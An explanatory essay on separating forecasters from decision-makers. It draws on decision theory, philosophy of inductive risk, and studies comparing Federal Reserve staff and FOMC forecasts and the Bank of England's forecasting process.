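# Should the systems that forecast consequences be institutionally separated from those that decide?

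## What it means to separate forecasting from deciding

Separating forecasting from deciding means that one person, body or system (the forecaster) predicts the likely consequences of each option, and another (the decision-maker) has the authority to choose. Central banks, budget offices and the designers of some AI systems split the work this way, though the details differ. The usual reason for the split is that decision-makers have a stake in the forecast. For example, a finance minister who wants to cut taxes needs a forecast of healthy growth to show that the government can afford the cut, and the minister's own officials may find it hard to produce a weaker one.

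In a simplified example with invented numbers, a central bank committee must either hold its interest rate or raise it, and only three things can happen over the next two years. The committee needs to know how likely each outcome is under each option, and how good or bad each would be.

| Outcome | Probability if the bank holds | Probability if the bank raises | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation back on target, no recession | 0.50 | 0.60 | 100 |
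| Inflation stays too high | 0.45 | 0.15 | 40 |
| Recession | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |

The standard rule of decision theory is to choose the action *a* that maximises

Σ p(o|a) × u(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *o*, p(o|a) is the probability of an outcome if the decision-maker takes action *a*, and u(o) is the value of that outcome. Holding scores 50 + 18 + 0 = 68. Raising scores 60 + 6 + 0 = 66. The committee should hold, narrowly.

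Suppose one member wants to raise the rate. She can argue that lasting inflation is worse than the table allows, worth 20 rather than 40, and then raising wins by 63 to 59. Or she can keep the values as they are and move five points of probability from recession to the good outcome if the rate rises, and then raising wins by 71 to 68. The first argument is about what the country should want, and she has to make it openly, while the second is a claim about the economy and looks like expertise. If she controls both the probabilities and the values, she can get the decision she wants without ever defending her values. Separating forecasting from deciding is meant to prevent this by denying her control of the probabilities.

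The two probability columns are conditional forecasts of what would happen if the bank followed a given course. A forecast that inflation "will be 2.5 per cent next year" instead includes the forecaster's guess about what the bank will do, so a committee cannot use it to compare options. If the bank holds, only the first column can ever be checked against what happens. Every forecaster's track record therefore leaves out how accurate the forecasts were for the options not chosen.

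### Svensson's division of labour

The monetary economist Lars Svensson has worked out in some detail how a central bank could divide the two jobs. Under the procedure that Svensson (2003), in *The Inflation Forecast and the Loss Function*, describes, the bank's economists take a range of interest-rate plans, each a path of rates over the coming quarters, and forecast inflation and the output gap under every one. (The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without strain.) The result is a menu, the "feasible set". The committee picks the item that looks best to it, by eye or with a formula that scores the loss in each period:

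L = ½[(π − π*)² + λx²].

Here π is inflation, π* the inflation target, x the output gap, and λ the weight the committee puts on output relative to inflation. With λ at 0.25, a committee considers a two-point output gap exactly as bad as inflation one point off target. The staff should not choose λ. Svensson proposes that the members vote on it and that the committee adopt and publish the median vote.

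The staff can supply only average forecasts if the economy responds roughly in proportion to the interest rate and the loss is quadratic. Otherwise, Svensson notes, they have to supply whole probability distributions. The separation is also incomplete, because Svensson lets the committee vote on the economy's potential output as well, which is an estimate of fact. A member who wants lower rates can move policy partway there by voting for a high estimate of potential output.

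The opposing view is that policymakers know things their staff do not, and that a rule telling them to take the staff's forecast as given wastes that knowledge. *The FOMC versus the Staff* (Romer and Romer, 2008) compares the two positions. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, do not behave as Svensson would like. They spend a large part of each meeting giving their own views of the economy, and they argue more about what a policy would do than about which result they would prefer. Romer and Romer hold that first principles cannot settle which position is right, because the answer depends on how well policymakers and staff each forecast, which may differ between countries and periods. Their own test, on American forecasts from 1979 to 2001, went mostly against the committee.

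The question is therefore partly empirical, but one part of it is structural. A policymaker can slant a forecast through the same channel she uses to add information, and an outsider who sees the forecast change cannot easily tell which she has done.

### Degrees of separation

At one extreme, a single body does both jobs, as when a finance ministry writes both the growth forecast and the budget based on it. Functional separation gives the two jobs to different people within one organisation. In Svensson's central bank, for example, the economists forecast and the committee sets the interest rate, but the economists' careers still depend on the bank. An AI system with one module that predicts and another that selects actions is separated in the same way.

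Institutional separation puts the forecaster in a different body, with its own protections for appointments, budget and publication. That body's forecast may be advisory, in which case the government can disagree and use its own numbers, with some embarrassment. Or it may be the official forecast, which the government must use for its budget, as in Britain since the Office for Budget Responsibility took on this role in 2010. An official forecaster has better protection than an adviser and also needs it more, because a half-point change in its growth forecast affects how much ministers can spend.

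More separation is not obviously better. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council examined how federal agencies assess the health risks of chemicals, and considered proposals to move that work out of the agencies. The National Academies' *Recommendations* from that inquiry call for a clear conceptual line between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but advise against a separate body. The committee's survey of agencies found "no clear evidence" that regulatory considerations influenced assessments more where the two staffs were less separated. The committee also saw a practical problem with separation, because assessors must know which policies are being considered to work out people's exposure under each, and new options emerge during the work. It preferred written assessments, review by outside scientists and common guidelines.

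That survey compared organisation charts and reputations but didn't score forecasts against outcomes, so it is weak evidence that separation does nothing for honesty. The committee's other point has held up better. It argued that the main problem with risk assessment was how little anyone knew about the hazards, and that moving the assessors to a separate organisation would not produce the missing data. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) went further towards mixing the two jobs, supplementing the 1983 scheme with a "less linear and more interactive" one.

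### Honesty and accuracy

A forecaster can be unbiased and still inaccurate. The average error, actual value minus forecast, measures bias, because misses in opposite directions cancel and only a consistent lean remains. A lean that suits the decision-maker is called optimism bias. The mean squared error measures accuracy, because squaring the misses before averaging them keeps them from cancelling and gives large ones more weight.

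Suppose a ministry and an independent council each forecast growth, in per cent, for five years.

| Year | Actual growth | Council's forecast | Council's error | Ministry's forecast | Ministry's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

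The council's average error is zero. The ministry's is −1.0, and its forecasts were too optimistic every year. But the ministry's mean squared error is 1.2, compared with 2.5 for the council, so anyone who had to use one set of forecasts without correcting it would have done better with the ministry's, despite their bias. Mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, which is 1.0 + 0.2 for the ministry and 0 + 2.5 for the council.

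The identity also shows why a steady bias is the easier fault to correct. A reader who has noticed the ministry's bias can subtract one point from each forecast and reduce the mean squared error to only 0.2, but no such correction will help with the council's forecasts. Subtracting a point works only while the bias is steady. If the ministry's bias grows in election years, readers won't know how much to subtract.

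Real cases are less clear-cut than this one. In the American data that Romer and Romer used, the committee's unemployment forecasts were less biased than the staff's, with an average error of −0.09 percentage points against −0.15. But the staff's forecasts were slightly more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.54 against 0.57. That gap is so small that it could easily be due to chance.

Average error is also poor evidence of a forecaster's honesty. A few bad shocks in a row will make an honest forecaster look biased, while a dishonest one who shades forecasts upward before elections and downward after them can have an average error of zero. We need a long record, or a comparison across many forecasters, to learn much about honesty.

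### Can a forecaster stay out of the values?

All of this assumes that the probabilities can come from someone who takes no position on the values. There is a small reason to doubt that, because even a single-number forecast carries an assumption about how much large errors matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of 2 per cent growth and a 10 per cent chance of a crash to −6 per cent. The mean of her forecast is 1.2 per cent and the median is 2 per cent. Svensson observes that which one she should publish depends on the loss function: the mean is right for someone whose losses grow with the square of the error, and the median for someone whose losses grow in proportion to it.

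The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin, but could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make this ethical judgment as part of doing science.

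Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that the scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to inoculate a child with it, and a veterinarian wants to inoculate a monkey. To put figures on it, suppose the physician counts the harm of a bad dose as 999 times the benefit of a good one, so she needs the probability that the batch is safe to be above 0.999. The veterinarian counts the harm as 19 times the benefit, so he needs a probability above 0.95. If the tests support a probability of 0.99, a laboratory that accepts the batch gives the physician the wrong answer, and one that rejects it gives the veterinarian the wrong answer. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because it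 gives the wrong answer in all the less strict cases. If the laboratory reports 0.99 instead, the physician can decline the batch and the veterinarian can use it.

Rudner had anticipated this. He wrote that to report a probability of 0.99 is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99, so the scientist still makes a value judgment, this time in accepting the probability. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. He admitted that his view still needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and that the difficulties "may be fatal" to it. Philosophers still disagree about who was right. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's modern defenders have not refuted Jeffrey.

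Jeffrey's reply is good enough for designing institutions in the simple case, where the forecaster already has a definite degree of belief. She can state it whatever anyone plans to do with it, and a scoring rule can reward her for doing so. Problems arise when she has no definite belief until she has built something to produce one.

Most forecasters of complicated things are in that position. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, point out that nobody can work out the probability of rain, or of a flood, from everything that science knows. Forecasters use computer models instead, and every model simplifies. Modellers take the most care over the quantities they think matter most, which is a social judgment. A weather agency in Europe tunes its global model to get European rainfall right, and people in an African country who depend on the same model then get worse rain forecasts.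 With other priorities, the model would have produced different probabilities from the same knowledge. Correcting for this afterwards is often infeasible, because modellers add to these models in layers over many years and errors in one part offset errors in another.

The paper distinguishes this from wishful thinking. Wanting accurate rainfall figures for Hamburg does not push the forecast towards rain or sun. Such priorities make the forecast less accurate for somebody without slanting it, so they count against the claim that a separate forecaster is value-free but hardly against the claim that she is honest. In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker accepted that social values influence climate probabilities but argued that Winsberg had exaggerated how much.

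Jeffrey's reply does not address the choice of scenarios. Somebody has to decide which options and outcomes to analyze, and Elabbar (2023) compares scientific advisers to museum curators because what they select matters as well as how they appraise it. In Svensson's procedure, the staff draw up the interest-rate plans, and the committee cannot choose a plan that it never sees. A forecaster could give correct probabilities for three options and still steer the decision by leaving out a fourth. The sensible remedy is to let the decision-maker or the public add options and have the forecaster forecast their consequences.

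The format of a report can also reintroduce value judgments. Katie Steele, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for advisers who must put their findings in a form policymakers can use. If the format offers "likely" and "very likely" and the adviser's belief falls near the boundary, she has to round, and it is natural to choose the term that risks the less serious mistake.

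Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, takes this point furthest. He agrees that probabilities and values are distinct in principle, but argues that in practice experts make so many small choices mixing the two that neither experts nor decision-makers can state their values separately and hand them to the other. That seems right for a large climate or epidemic model but too strong for an interest-rate committee, whose values, on Svensson's account, consist of a target and a single weight, which are easy to state and hand over.

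How well Jeffrey's reply works therefore depends on the subject. David Frank argues in *Making Uncertainties Explicit* that it holds where the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and where neither side is likely to misread or manipulate the reported probabilities. He thinks climate science does not meet these conditions. A forecast of next quarter's inflation, made by a staff with decades of past forecasts to check, probably comes close to meeting them. A forecast of how a tax that no country has ever levied would affect employment is much further from meeting them, because switching models could easily change the estimate by more than its stated margin of error.

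## The Federal Reserve: staff forecasts and committee forecasts

The US Federal Reserve offers an unusually direct comparison between forecasts by staff and forecasts by the people who decide, because it has produced both since 1979, for the same variables and within days of each other. Before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), economists at the Board of Governors write a full forecast of the economy for a confidential briefing book, formerly called the Greenbook and now the Tealbook. The committee's nineteen participants (seven governors and the presidents of the twelve regional Reserve Banks) read it and then submit their own forecasts. The Fed publishes a summary of the participants' forecasts within weeks at most, but withholds the staff forecast for five years.

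Participants originally made forecasts twice a year, for a report that Congress requires. They have done so quarterly since 2007, and since 2012 they have also projected the interest rate, which the Fed plots as anonymous dots. Former Fed chair Bernanke (2025) points out in *Improving Fed communications* that each participant assumes whatever interest-rate path he or she considers appropriate. Two participants who agree completely about how the economy works can therefore submit different inflation forecasts because one of them wants higher rates. The public cannot tell when this happens, because the Fed does not show which inflation forecast goes with which dot. In 2012 the committee tried to agree on a joint forecast and failed, because nineteen people with different views, many of them based far from Washington, could not settle on one within a two-day meeting.

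This is functional separation only, because the forecasters work for the Board, whose governors hold seven of the nineteen seats.

### Weighing two forecasts

Romer and Romer wanted to know whether the committee's forecasts contained anything useful that the staff's did not. They collected the forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth that both groups made between 1979 and 2001. For the committee's figure they usually took the midpoint of the range that remains after dropping the three highest and three lowest forecasts. Then they estimated

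X = a + bS + cP + e,

where X is what actually happened, S the staff forecast, P the policymakers' forecast, a a constant, and e the part of the outcome that neither forecast explains. The coefficient b is the weight that someone holding both forecasts should put on the staff's, and c is the weight for the committee's. The test is mainly about c. If c is positive, then for any given staff forecast, the outcome tends to be higher when the committee's forecast is higher, so the members know something that their staff do not. If c is zero, a reader who has the staff forecast can ignore the committee's. Members who made the best use of everything they had, including the staff forecast in front of them, would produce a c of one and a b of zero.

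The results were close to the reverse for inflation and unemployment. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Weight on staff (b) | Weight on committee (c) | Staff's mean squared error | Committee's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 (0.39) | −0.10 (0.37) | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 (0.38) | −0.03 (0.40) | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Growth | 0.25 (0.49) | 0.63 (0.52) | 2.10 | 1.99 |

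Suppose the staff forecast 3 per cent inflation and the committee forecasts 4 per cent. With the estimated constant of −0.20, the best prediction of inflation is 2.7 per cent, slightly lower than the 2.8 per cent it would be if the committee had also forecast 3 per cent.

This is odd, because the members could have copied the staff forecast. They also had up to two weeks of additional data and a better idea of how they would set interest rates. On inflation, their changes to the staff forecast made it less accurate, and the difference in mean squared error is too large to attribute to chance. Some of that difference comes from bias. Both groups predicted too much inflation on average, the committee by 0.38 points and the staff by 0.25. Subtracting the squared biases from the mean squared errors leaves about 0.75 for the committee and 0.65 for the staff, so correcting each group's forecasts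 by a constant amount would have closed nearly half of the gap.

The weights are much less certain than they appear in the table. With a standard error of 0.37, the committee's true weight for inflation could plausibly be from about −0.8 to 0.6. The 68 forecasts of each variable cover only 24 calendar years, because most years appear three times (in July of the year before, in February and in July). For unemployment, "no value added" mostly means that there are too few data to detect any. For growth, the estimates favor the committee, though neither weight is clearly different from zero.

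The results also differed between the two halves of Romer and Romer's sample, the first ending in July 1990 and the second starting in February 1991.

| | Staff, 1979–90 | Committee, 1979–90 | Staff, 1991–2001 | Committee, 1991–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.54 | −0.54 | 0.84 | −0.22 |
| Unemployment | 1.59 | −0.66 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Growth | 0.86 | −0.03 | −0.81 | 1.74 |

The committee's growth forecasts added nothing to the staff's in the first half of the sample but were clearly useful in the second. The second-half weights were 1.74 on the committee's forecast and −0.81 on the staff's, so when the committee expected more growth than the staff, actual growth tended to exceed even the committee's figure. It would be unwise to rely on the exact weights, because the second half covers only twelve years of outcomes. Still, the headline finding that policymakers add nothing depends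 heavily on the 1980s.

### From forecasts to interest rates

If the committee's departures from the staff forecast were mostly noise, it matters whether members acted on them. Romer and Romer had already used the records of past meetings to find how much the committee meant to change the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate it targets. They subtracted the change that the staff forecast would normally lead to, then checked whether the remainder was larger when the two forecasts disagreed.

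When the committee forecast inflation one percentage point higher than the staff did, the interest rate ended up about 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points) higher than usual. The rate was about 50 basis points lower when the committee's unemployment forecast was one point above the staff's. The inflation estimate has a standard error of 20 basis points, so zero is within its margin of error. Disagreements of a full point were rare. The inflation forecasts typically differed by about 0.3 points, which corresponds to about 9 basis points on the interest rate, well under half of the quarter-point step by which the Fed now usually moves.

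The direction of causation is also unclear. A member who already wants higher rates has a reason to submit a higher inflation forecast, and the regression can't distinguish this from a forecast that led the member to want higher rates. The transcripts provide a little evidence. In July 1979 several members said that the staff were underestimating inflation, and the committee kept policy tight. In February 1982 the forecasts also differed, but members argued about growth in the money supply. In February 1991 members openly overruled the staff. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, thought that the staff's inflation forecast was too high and that rates might have to fall further as insurance. Inflation came out closer to the staff's forecast in 1979 and 1982, but closer to the committee's in 1991, the clearest case of overruling.

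A remark from the 1991 meeting shows how hard it is to separate forecasting from deciding in practice. Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Fed, called the staff forecast rosy and added that he would "rather err on the side of too much stimulus". He was making both a claim about the economy and a value judgment, and a reader of the transcript cannot tell how much each contributed to his view.

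Romer and Romer concluded that the Fed might do better with something like Svensson's division of labour. Their evidence gives that proposal some support on inflation, but they did not test it directly, since they did not compare forecasts conditional on different interest rates.

### The replies

Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, re-examined the same 68 observations and argued that the verdict was too harsh. Their best point is that the two sets of forecasts were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 for inflation and unemployment and 0.97 for growth. A regression can weigh such similar forecasts against each other only by using the small differences between them. Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* likewise found little difference between the two.

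Franses and his co-authors also compared median squared errors, which a few very large misses cannot dominate. The staff had lower errors on inflation (0.19 against 0.28), the committee had lower errors on growth (1.04 against 1.22), and the two were nearly equal on unemployment. They judged the two sets of forecasts "equally good or equally bad". That is fair overall, but the staff forecast inflation better on both measures, and inflation is the variable a central bank controls most.

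The rest of their case is weaker. They argue that the committee's published forecast is a noisy measure of what its members know, and that this noise distorts an ordinary regression. The correction they use gives weights of 4.77 on the staff's inflation forecast and −3.64 on the committee's, with standard errors above 2. These weights are unsuitable for forecasting and, if anything, confirm that 24 years of outcomes are too few to distinguish between two forecasts this similar.

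They also report that the committee has "significant expertise", because its departures from the staff forecast are partly predictable from its own previous forecast and recent economic data. But predictable departures do not necessarily improve the forecast. Apart from the current staff forecast, the most consistent predictor was the committee's own previous forecast, and members who were merely slow to change their minds would produce the same pattern.

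Finally, they reject the interest-rate regression as inconsistent with the forecasting one. Their derivation treats the policy shock as the unexpected part of inflation, unemployment or growth. But Romer and Romer's shock is the unexpected part of the change in the interest rate, so the objection does not apply.

Ellis and Liu (2013), in *Do FOMC forecasts add value to staff forecasts?*, examined the governors' forecasts separately from the regional presidents'. The presidents tended to forecast higher inflation, higher growth and lower unemployment than the governors. Their forecasts added value to the staff's on growth and unemployment, while the governors' added value on inflation. Romer and Romer's midpoint combines the two groups' forecasts, so it can hide useful information that only one group has. The presidents run banks around the country and talk to local businesses, which might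 explain why they know more about growth and jobs, though the result alone does not establish this explanation.

Sheng (2015), in *Evaluating the economic forecasts of FOMC members*, studied individual members' forecasts from 1992 to 2003. Members tended to predict too little growth, but their forecasts contained considerable information about growth that commercial forecasters lacked. Beating commercial forecasters is easier than beating the staff, especially for people who have just read the staff forecast, but the finding fits the committee's better performance on growth after 1991.

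*The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel 2018), the main test on later data, found that policymakers had improved on the staff forecasts in more recent years, especially when economic conditions were bad or uncertain. That pattern is the most serious problem for a rule that policymakers must accept the staff forecast. Forecasting models rely on past relationships, which are least reliable in a crisis, when a wrong interest rate also does the most damage. The rule could therefore do the most harm in those periods, even if it looks harmless on average.

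Another defence of the committee is that it was never trying to produce the most accurate forecast. Nunes, in *Do Central Banks' Forecasts Take Into Account Public Opinion and Views?*, describes a theory by Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent in which members distrust the staff's model and plan for harmful outcomes that could follow if the model were wrong. On this theory, their forecasts describe the cases they want to guard against, so it is a mistake to score them by mean squared error. The theory may well be right about how members think. But when a committee forecasts this way, its values affect its probabilities, and outsiders who read the published numbers as plain predictions will misunderstand them.

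### How good were the staff?

The case for deferring to the staff depends on the staff being good forecasters, not just better than the committee. In an earlier paper, Romer and Romer (2000) found that the staff clearly beat private forecasters on both inflation and growth up to 1991. When D'Agostino and Whelan added ten years of data in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (2008), most of that advantage disappeared.

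They compared the staff's forecasts with those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of private analysts, and measured both against simple rules. The rule for inflation was to predict its average over the past four quarters, and the rule for growth was to predict its historical average. The table gives each forecast's mean squared error one year ahead, divided by the rule's, so a number above 1 means the forecast was worse than the rule.

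| One year ahead | Staff, 1974–91 | Private, 1974–91 | Staff, 1992–2001 | Private, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.18 |
| Growth | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.29 | 1.06 |

In the later period, assuming average growth would have predicted growth better than the staff's forecasts did. The staff's inflation forecasts still had smaller errors than those of private forecasters. But when D'Agostino and Whelan ran a regression like the one above, with private forecasters in place of the committee, the weight on the staff's one-year inflation forecast fell from 1.57 to a statistically insignificant 0.28. The staff kept a clear lead only in forecasts for the current quarter and the next one or two, mainly for inflation.

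Inflation and growth also became much steadier after the mid-1980s, so everyone's errors shrank, but the remaining movement was harder to predict. That explains why the staff lost ground to the simple rules, but not why they lost ground to private forecasters, who faced the same economy. If the staff's earlier lead had come only from their size and expertise, it should have lasted. Part of it may have come from inside knowledge of what the Fed was likely to do, which outsiders could also use once the Fed became more open about its intentions in the 1990s.

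The committee's growth forecasts became useful in the same decade that the staff's became less accurate than a historical average. The members may have become better forecasters, but they also had a weaker staff forecast to improve on.

The staff's later record is not much better. *The Accuracy of Forecasts Prepared for the Federal Open Market Committee* (Chang and Hanson, 2015) compares staff forecasts from 1997 to 2008 with those of simple statistical models. About a hundred economists, research assistants and other staff work on each forecast, according to Central Banking's *FOMC forecasts perform better in short- than long-term, Fed paper finds*, yet it is not clear that the staff forecasts substantially outperform the models. They did better at short horizons than at long ones, but the committee most needs the long-horizon forecasts because interest rates take a year or more to have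 much of their effect.

### Publishing the staff forecast

The Fed will not release the staff forecasts made in 2022 until the end of 2027 because of the five-year delay, so outsiders cannot yet compare staff and committee forecasts over the whole of the inflation surge that followed the pandemic. For now, the public has only the description in the minutes. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for July report that the staff expected inflation to fall over the rest of the year and to be about 2 per cent in 2028, which is the only numerical inflation forecast in the passage.

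Bernanke proposed in 2025 that the Fed publish a staff forecast every quarter, together with the committee's decision. The staff would be responsible for the forecast, and the committee would not have to approve it. His model is the European Central Bank, which also has a large and scattered committee and already publishes a staff forecast with limited oversight by policymakers. Fed policymakers already answer a written question about whether they agree with the staff forecast, and the Fed keeps those answers confidential for five years as well. Bernanke would have the Fed publish a summary of the answers promptly, so that the public could see where the committee and the staff differ and why.

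Some staff worry that they could not be frank with the committee if their forecasts went straight to the public. For example, they might hesitate to show the effects of a possible tax change, in case the Fed appeared to be judging it. Bernanke's answer is to publish a baseline that stays close to current government policy and keep the more sensitive scenarios internal. That solves the problem for most forecasts of tax and spending changes, but it helps less when the staff expect a recession and know that the headline will cause trouble for the people they work for.

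Parts of the proposal would also weaken the separation. Bernanke suggests briefing policymakers on the forecast before each meeting, and expects regular discussion to bring the staff's views and the committee's closer together. He counts this as an advantage because the markets would then take the staff forecast more seriously. But two forecasts are most useful when they are independent, and staff who know what the committee wants to hear may move towards it without being told to. Bernanke would leave the final decision on the forecast to the staff, but the committee would choose which alternative scenarios to publish, and so would control some of what the public can compare.

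The Fed has not adopted the plan, and the future of the committee's own projections is now uncertain too. In June 2026, at his first meeting as chair, Kevin Warsh declined to submit any, so the new set of interest-rate dots had 18 entries instead of 19 (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). He explained that submitting a dot did not help him conduct policy, though he encouraged colleagues to continue (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*). His wider objection, according to American Banker's *Federal Open Market Committee meeting*, is that policymakers who have published a forecast feel pressure to stick to it after conditions change.

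Warsh set up a task force on communications and expected it to propose changes to the projections. He hoped that most of his task forces would finish by the end of the year. Peter Fisher, Arminio Fraga and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, lead the communications task force (Federal Reserve, *Communications*, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) still released a new set of the committee's projections in September.

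In *Warsh's communications dilemma*, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz compare Bernanke's plan with two others. Michael Bordo, Andrew Levin and Mickey Levy would have the committee publish how it might respond under several scenarios. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz themselves would link each participant's dot to the forecasts behind it. This small change would show whether a member who wants higher rates expects more inflation than her colleagues or is less willing to tolerate it, which the present format hides. If the Fed instead dropped the committee's projections and kept the staff forecast secret, outsiders would have no numerical forecast from either group for five years.

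### Political pressure

All of these studies concern accuracy, and they examine separation within a single institution. Neither the staff nor the committee needed a favorable forecast to pay for a tax cut or win an election. Between 1979 and 2001, both were on average too pessimistic about inflation, unemployment and growth, the opposite of what we would expect from forecasters trying to flatter a government.

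The nearest thing to evidence on political influence comes from Nunes, who asked why the committee departed from its staff. He compared both sets of forecasts with those of the White House and private forecasters. The committee's forecast was on the same side of the staff's as the White House's at least three-quarters of the time. On average, when the gap between the White House and staff forecasts widened by one point, the committee's forecast moved towards the White House's by about 0.25 points for inflation, 0.3 for growth and 0.4 for unemployment.

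This may reflect deference to the president, but the committee's forecasts leaned towards those of private forecasters in much the same way. Nunes notes that several motives would produce the same pattern, including the committee's duty to represent a range of public views and a sensible wish to average different forecasts. The committee's forecasts were somewhat less accurate as a result, because it gave outside forecasts more weight than their record justified.

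The committee's forecasts showed little of the White House's optimism. In the July forecasts of growth for the following year, the White House predicted 3.2 per cent on average, the committee 2.8 and the staff 2.7. Actual growth was 2.7. The elected government, which was preparing a budget, was half a point too optimistic. The Fed's experience can show whether policymakers improve on their staff's forecasts, and the answer seems to depend on the variable and the period. But it is little guide to what happens when the person who receives the forecast badly needs it to be higher.

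## The Bank of England: from a shared forecast to a staff proposal

At the Federal Reserve, researchers can compare the staff's forecast with the committee's because the two groups forecast separately. Until 2025, the Bank of England's staff and policymakers made one forecast together. The policymakers are the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee: the governor, three deputy governors, the chief economist and four outsiders appointed by the chancellor. Each member has one vote on Bank Rate, the interest rate the committee sets, and answers for that vote individually, but all nine shared responsibility for the forecast.

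### Six weeks of joint work

The fullest account of the old process is the review that the Bank commissioned from Bernanke after the inflation surge, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024). He sat in on the forecast round before the November 2023 decision.

The staff began about six weeks before the policy meeting by updating the previous quarter's forecast for new data. A week later they settled the figures for the current and next quarters, mostly with short-term statistical methods. Committee members joined three or four weeks before the meeting, when the staff showed them a provisional forecast. The members questioned it and asked for changes, and the two groups kept meeting until the members were satisfied. The committee approved the forecast in the week before it voted on Bank Rate, and the Bank published the forecast and the decision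 together.

The members made important changes to the forecasts. For example, they came to believe that high inflation was feeding into wages more strongly than the models showed, so they changed the inflation and wage forecasts. They usually added each quarter's adjustments to those from earlier quarters.

The Bank described the forecast as the committee's "best collective judgement", a phrase it never defined. Bernanke took it to mean that all the members, or perhaps a majority, were comfortable with the broad outline. A member could vote against the interest-rate decision but had no formal way to dissent from the forecast. An earlier reviewer suggested in 2012 that the committee vote on the forecast too, but the Bank did not take this up.

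The Bank of England separated forecasting from deciding less than the Fed did, because the people choosing the interest rate also had the last word on the forecast and worked on both in the same few weeks. In a footnote, Bernanke raised a question he had heard several times at the Bank, whether the forecast was an input to the decision or a "joint product" with it. He told Parliament that the phrase worried him because it suggested that members sometimes settled on a policy and then asked how to explain it (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024). He added that he was sure the forecast did inform decisions, and he never claimed to have caught the committee distorting a forecast.

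### The interest rate that nobody intended

Any forecast of inflation needs an assumption about interest rates, and the committee's main assumption was that rates would follow the path financial markets expected. Members therefore did not have to announce their own plans, but markets sometimes expected rates that the committee did not intend to set.

In an example with invented numbers, Bank Rate is 4 per cent and the committee plans to keep it there, while markets expect it to rise to 5 per cent within a year. An extra percentage point on the interest rate lowers growth next year by half a percentage point and inflation in two years' time by the same amount.

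| Assumed path | Bank Rate in a year | Growth next year | Inflation in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What markets expect | 5.0 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| What the committee intends | 4.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The Bank's main forecast is the first row, with a shrinking economy and inflation below the 2 per cent target. No member expects either. A professional investor can infer from the low inflation forecast that the committee thinks markets expect too high a rate. Once investors act on that and lower their expectations, the forecast is out of date. Most other people hear that the Bank is predicting a recession. The Bank also published a version that held the rate constant, which in this example would match the second row, but it got less attention.

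The committee could make the main forecast look more sensible by assuming stronger demand than it expects, enough to bring inflation back to 2.0 per cent in the first row. Investors would then conclude that the committee was happy with a rate of 5 per cent. Bernanke liked this remedy least of the four he discussed, because it would mislead markets about the committee's intentions.

The committee seems to have slanted its forecasts at times, though not to flatter a government or win an election. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), an economist who joined the committee in 2024, describes "quite material" adjustments that it made when forecast inflation under the market path for interest rates strayed too far from target. The committee made them to send the right signal about interest rates.

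The clearest real case is from November 2022, when the Bank forecast a long recession that never came. Much of the predicted recession resulted from assuming that interest rates would follow the path markets expected, which was probably higher than the committee expected. The governor told reporters that the recession would be much shallower if rates stayed constant, and that the committee's own view of rates was closer to the constant path.

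The committee had a similar problem with taxes and spending, because it normally assumed only policies that the government had already announced. In February 2021 it assumed that the furlough scheme, which supported the wages of workers laid off in the pandemic, was about to end. Almost everyone expected the government to renew the scheme, and it soon did, so the Bank's unemployment forecast proved too high. Bernanke told the Treasury Committee that he had met "a great deal of anxiety" about the Bank forecasting the government's next moves, including from the Treasury's own representative. The Fed's staff can assume whatever tax policy they think likely, partly because their forecast is secret. The Bank's staff might not have the same freedom if their forecast were published.

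### What Bernanke recommended and what he left alone

The most serious faults Bernanke found were mundane. Software was out of date, and staff often had to move results from one model to another by hand. The Bank's central model, COMPASS, assumed that people's long-run expectations of inflation stayed at 2 per cent, so inflation in the model always returned to target eventually. Staff told him they barely used COMPASS for economic analysis any more. He also thought that building each forecast on the last one, with layers of old adjustments, could hide errors in the underlying models.

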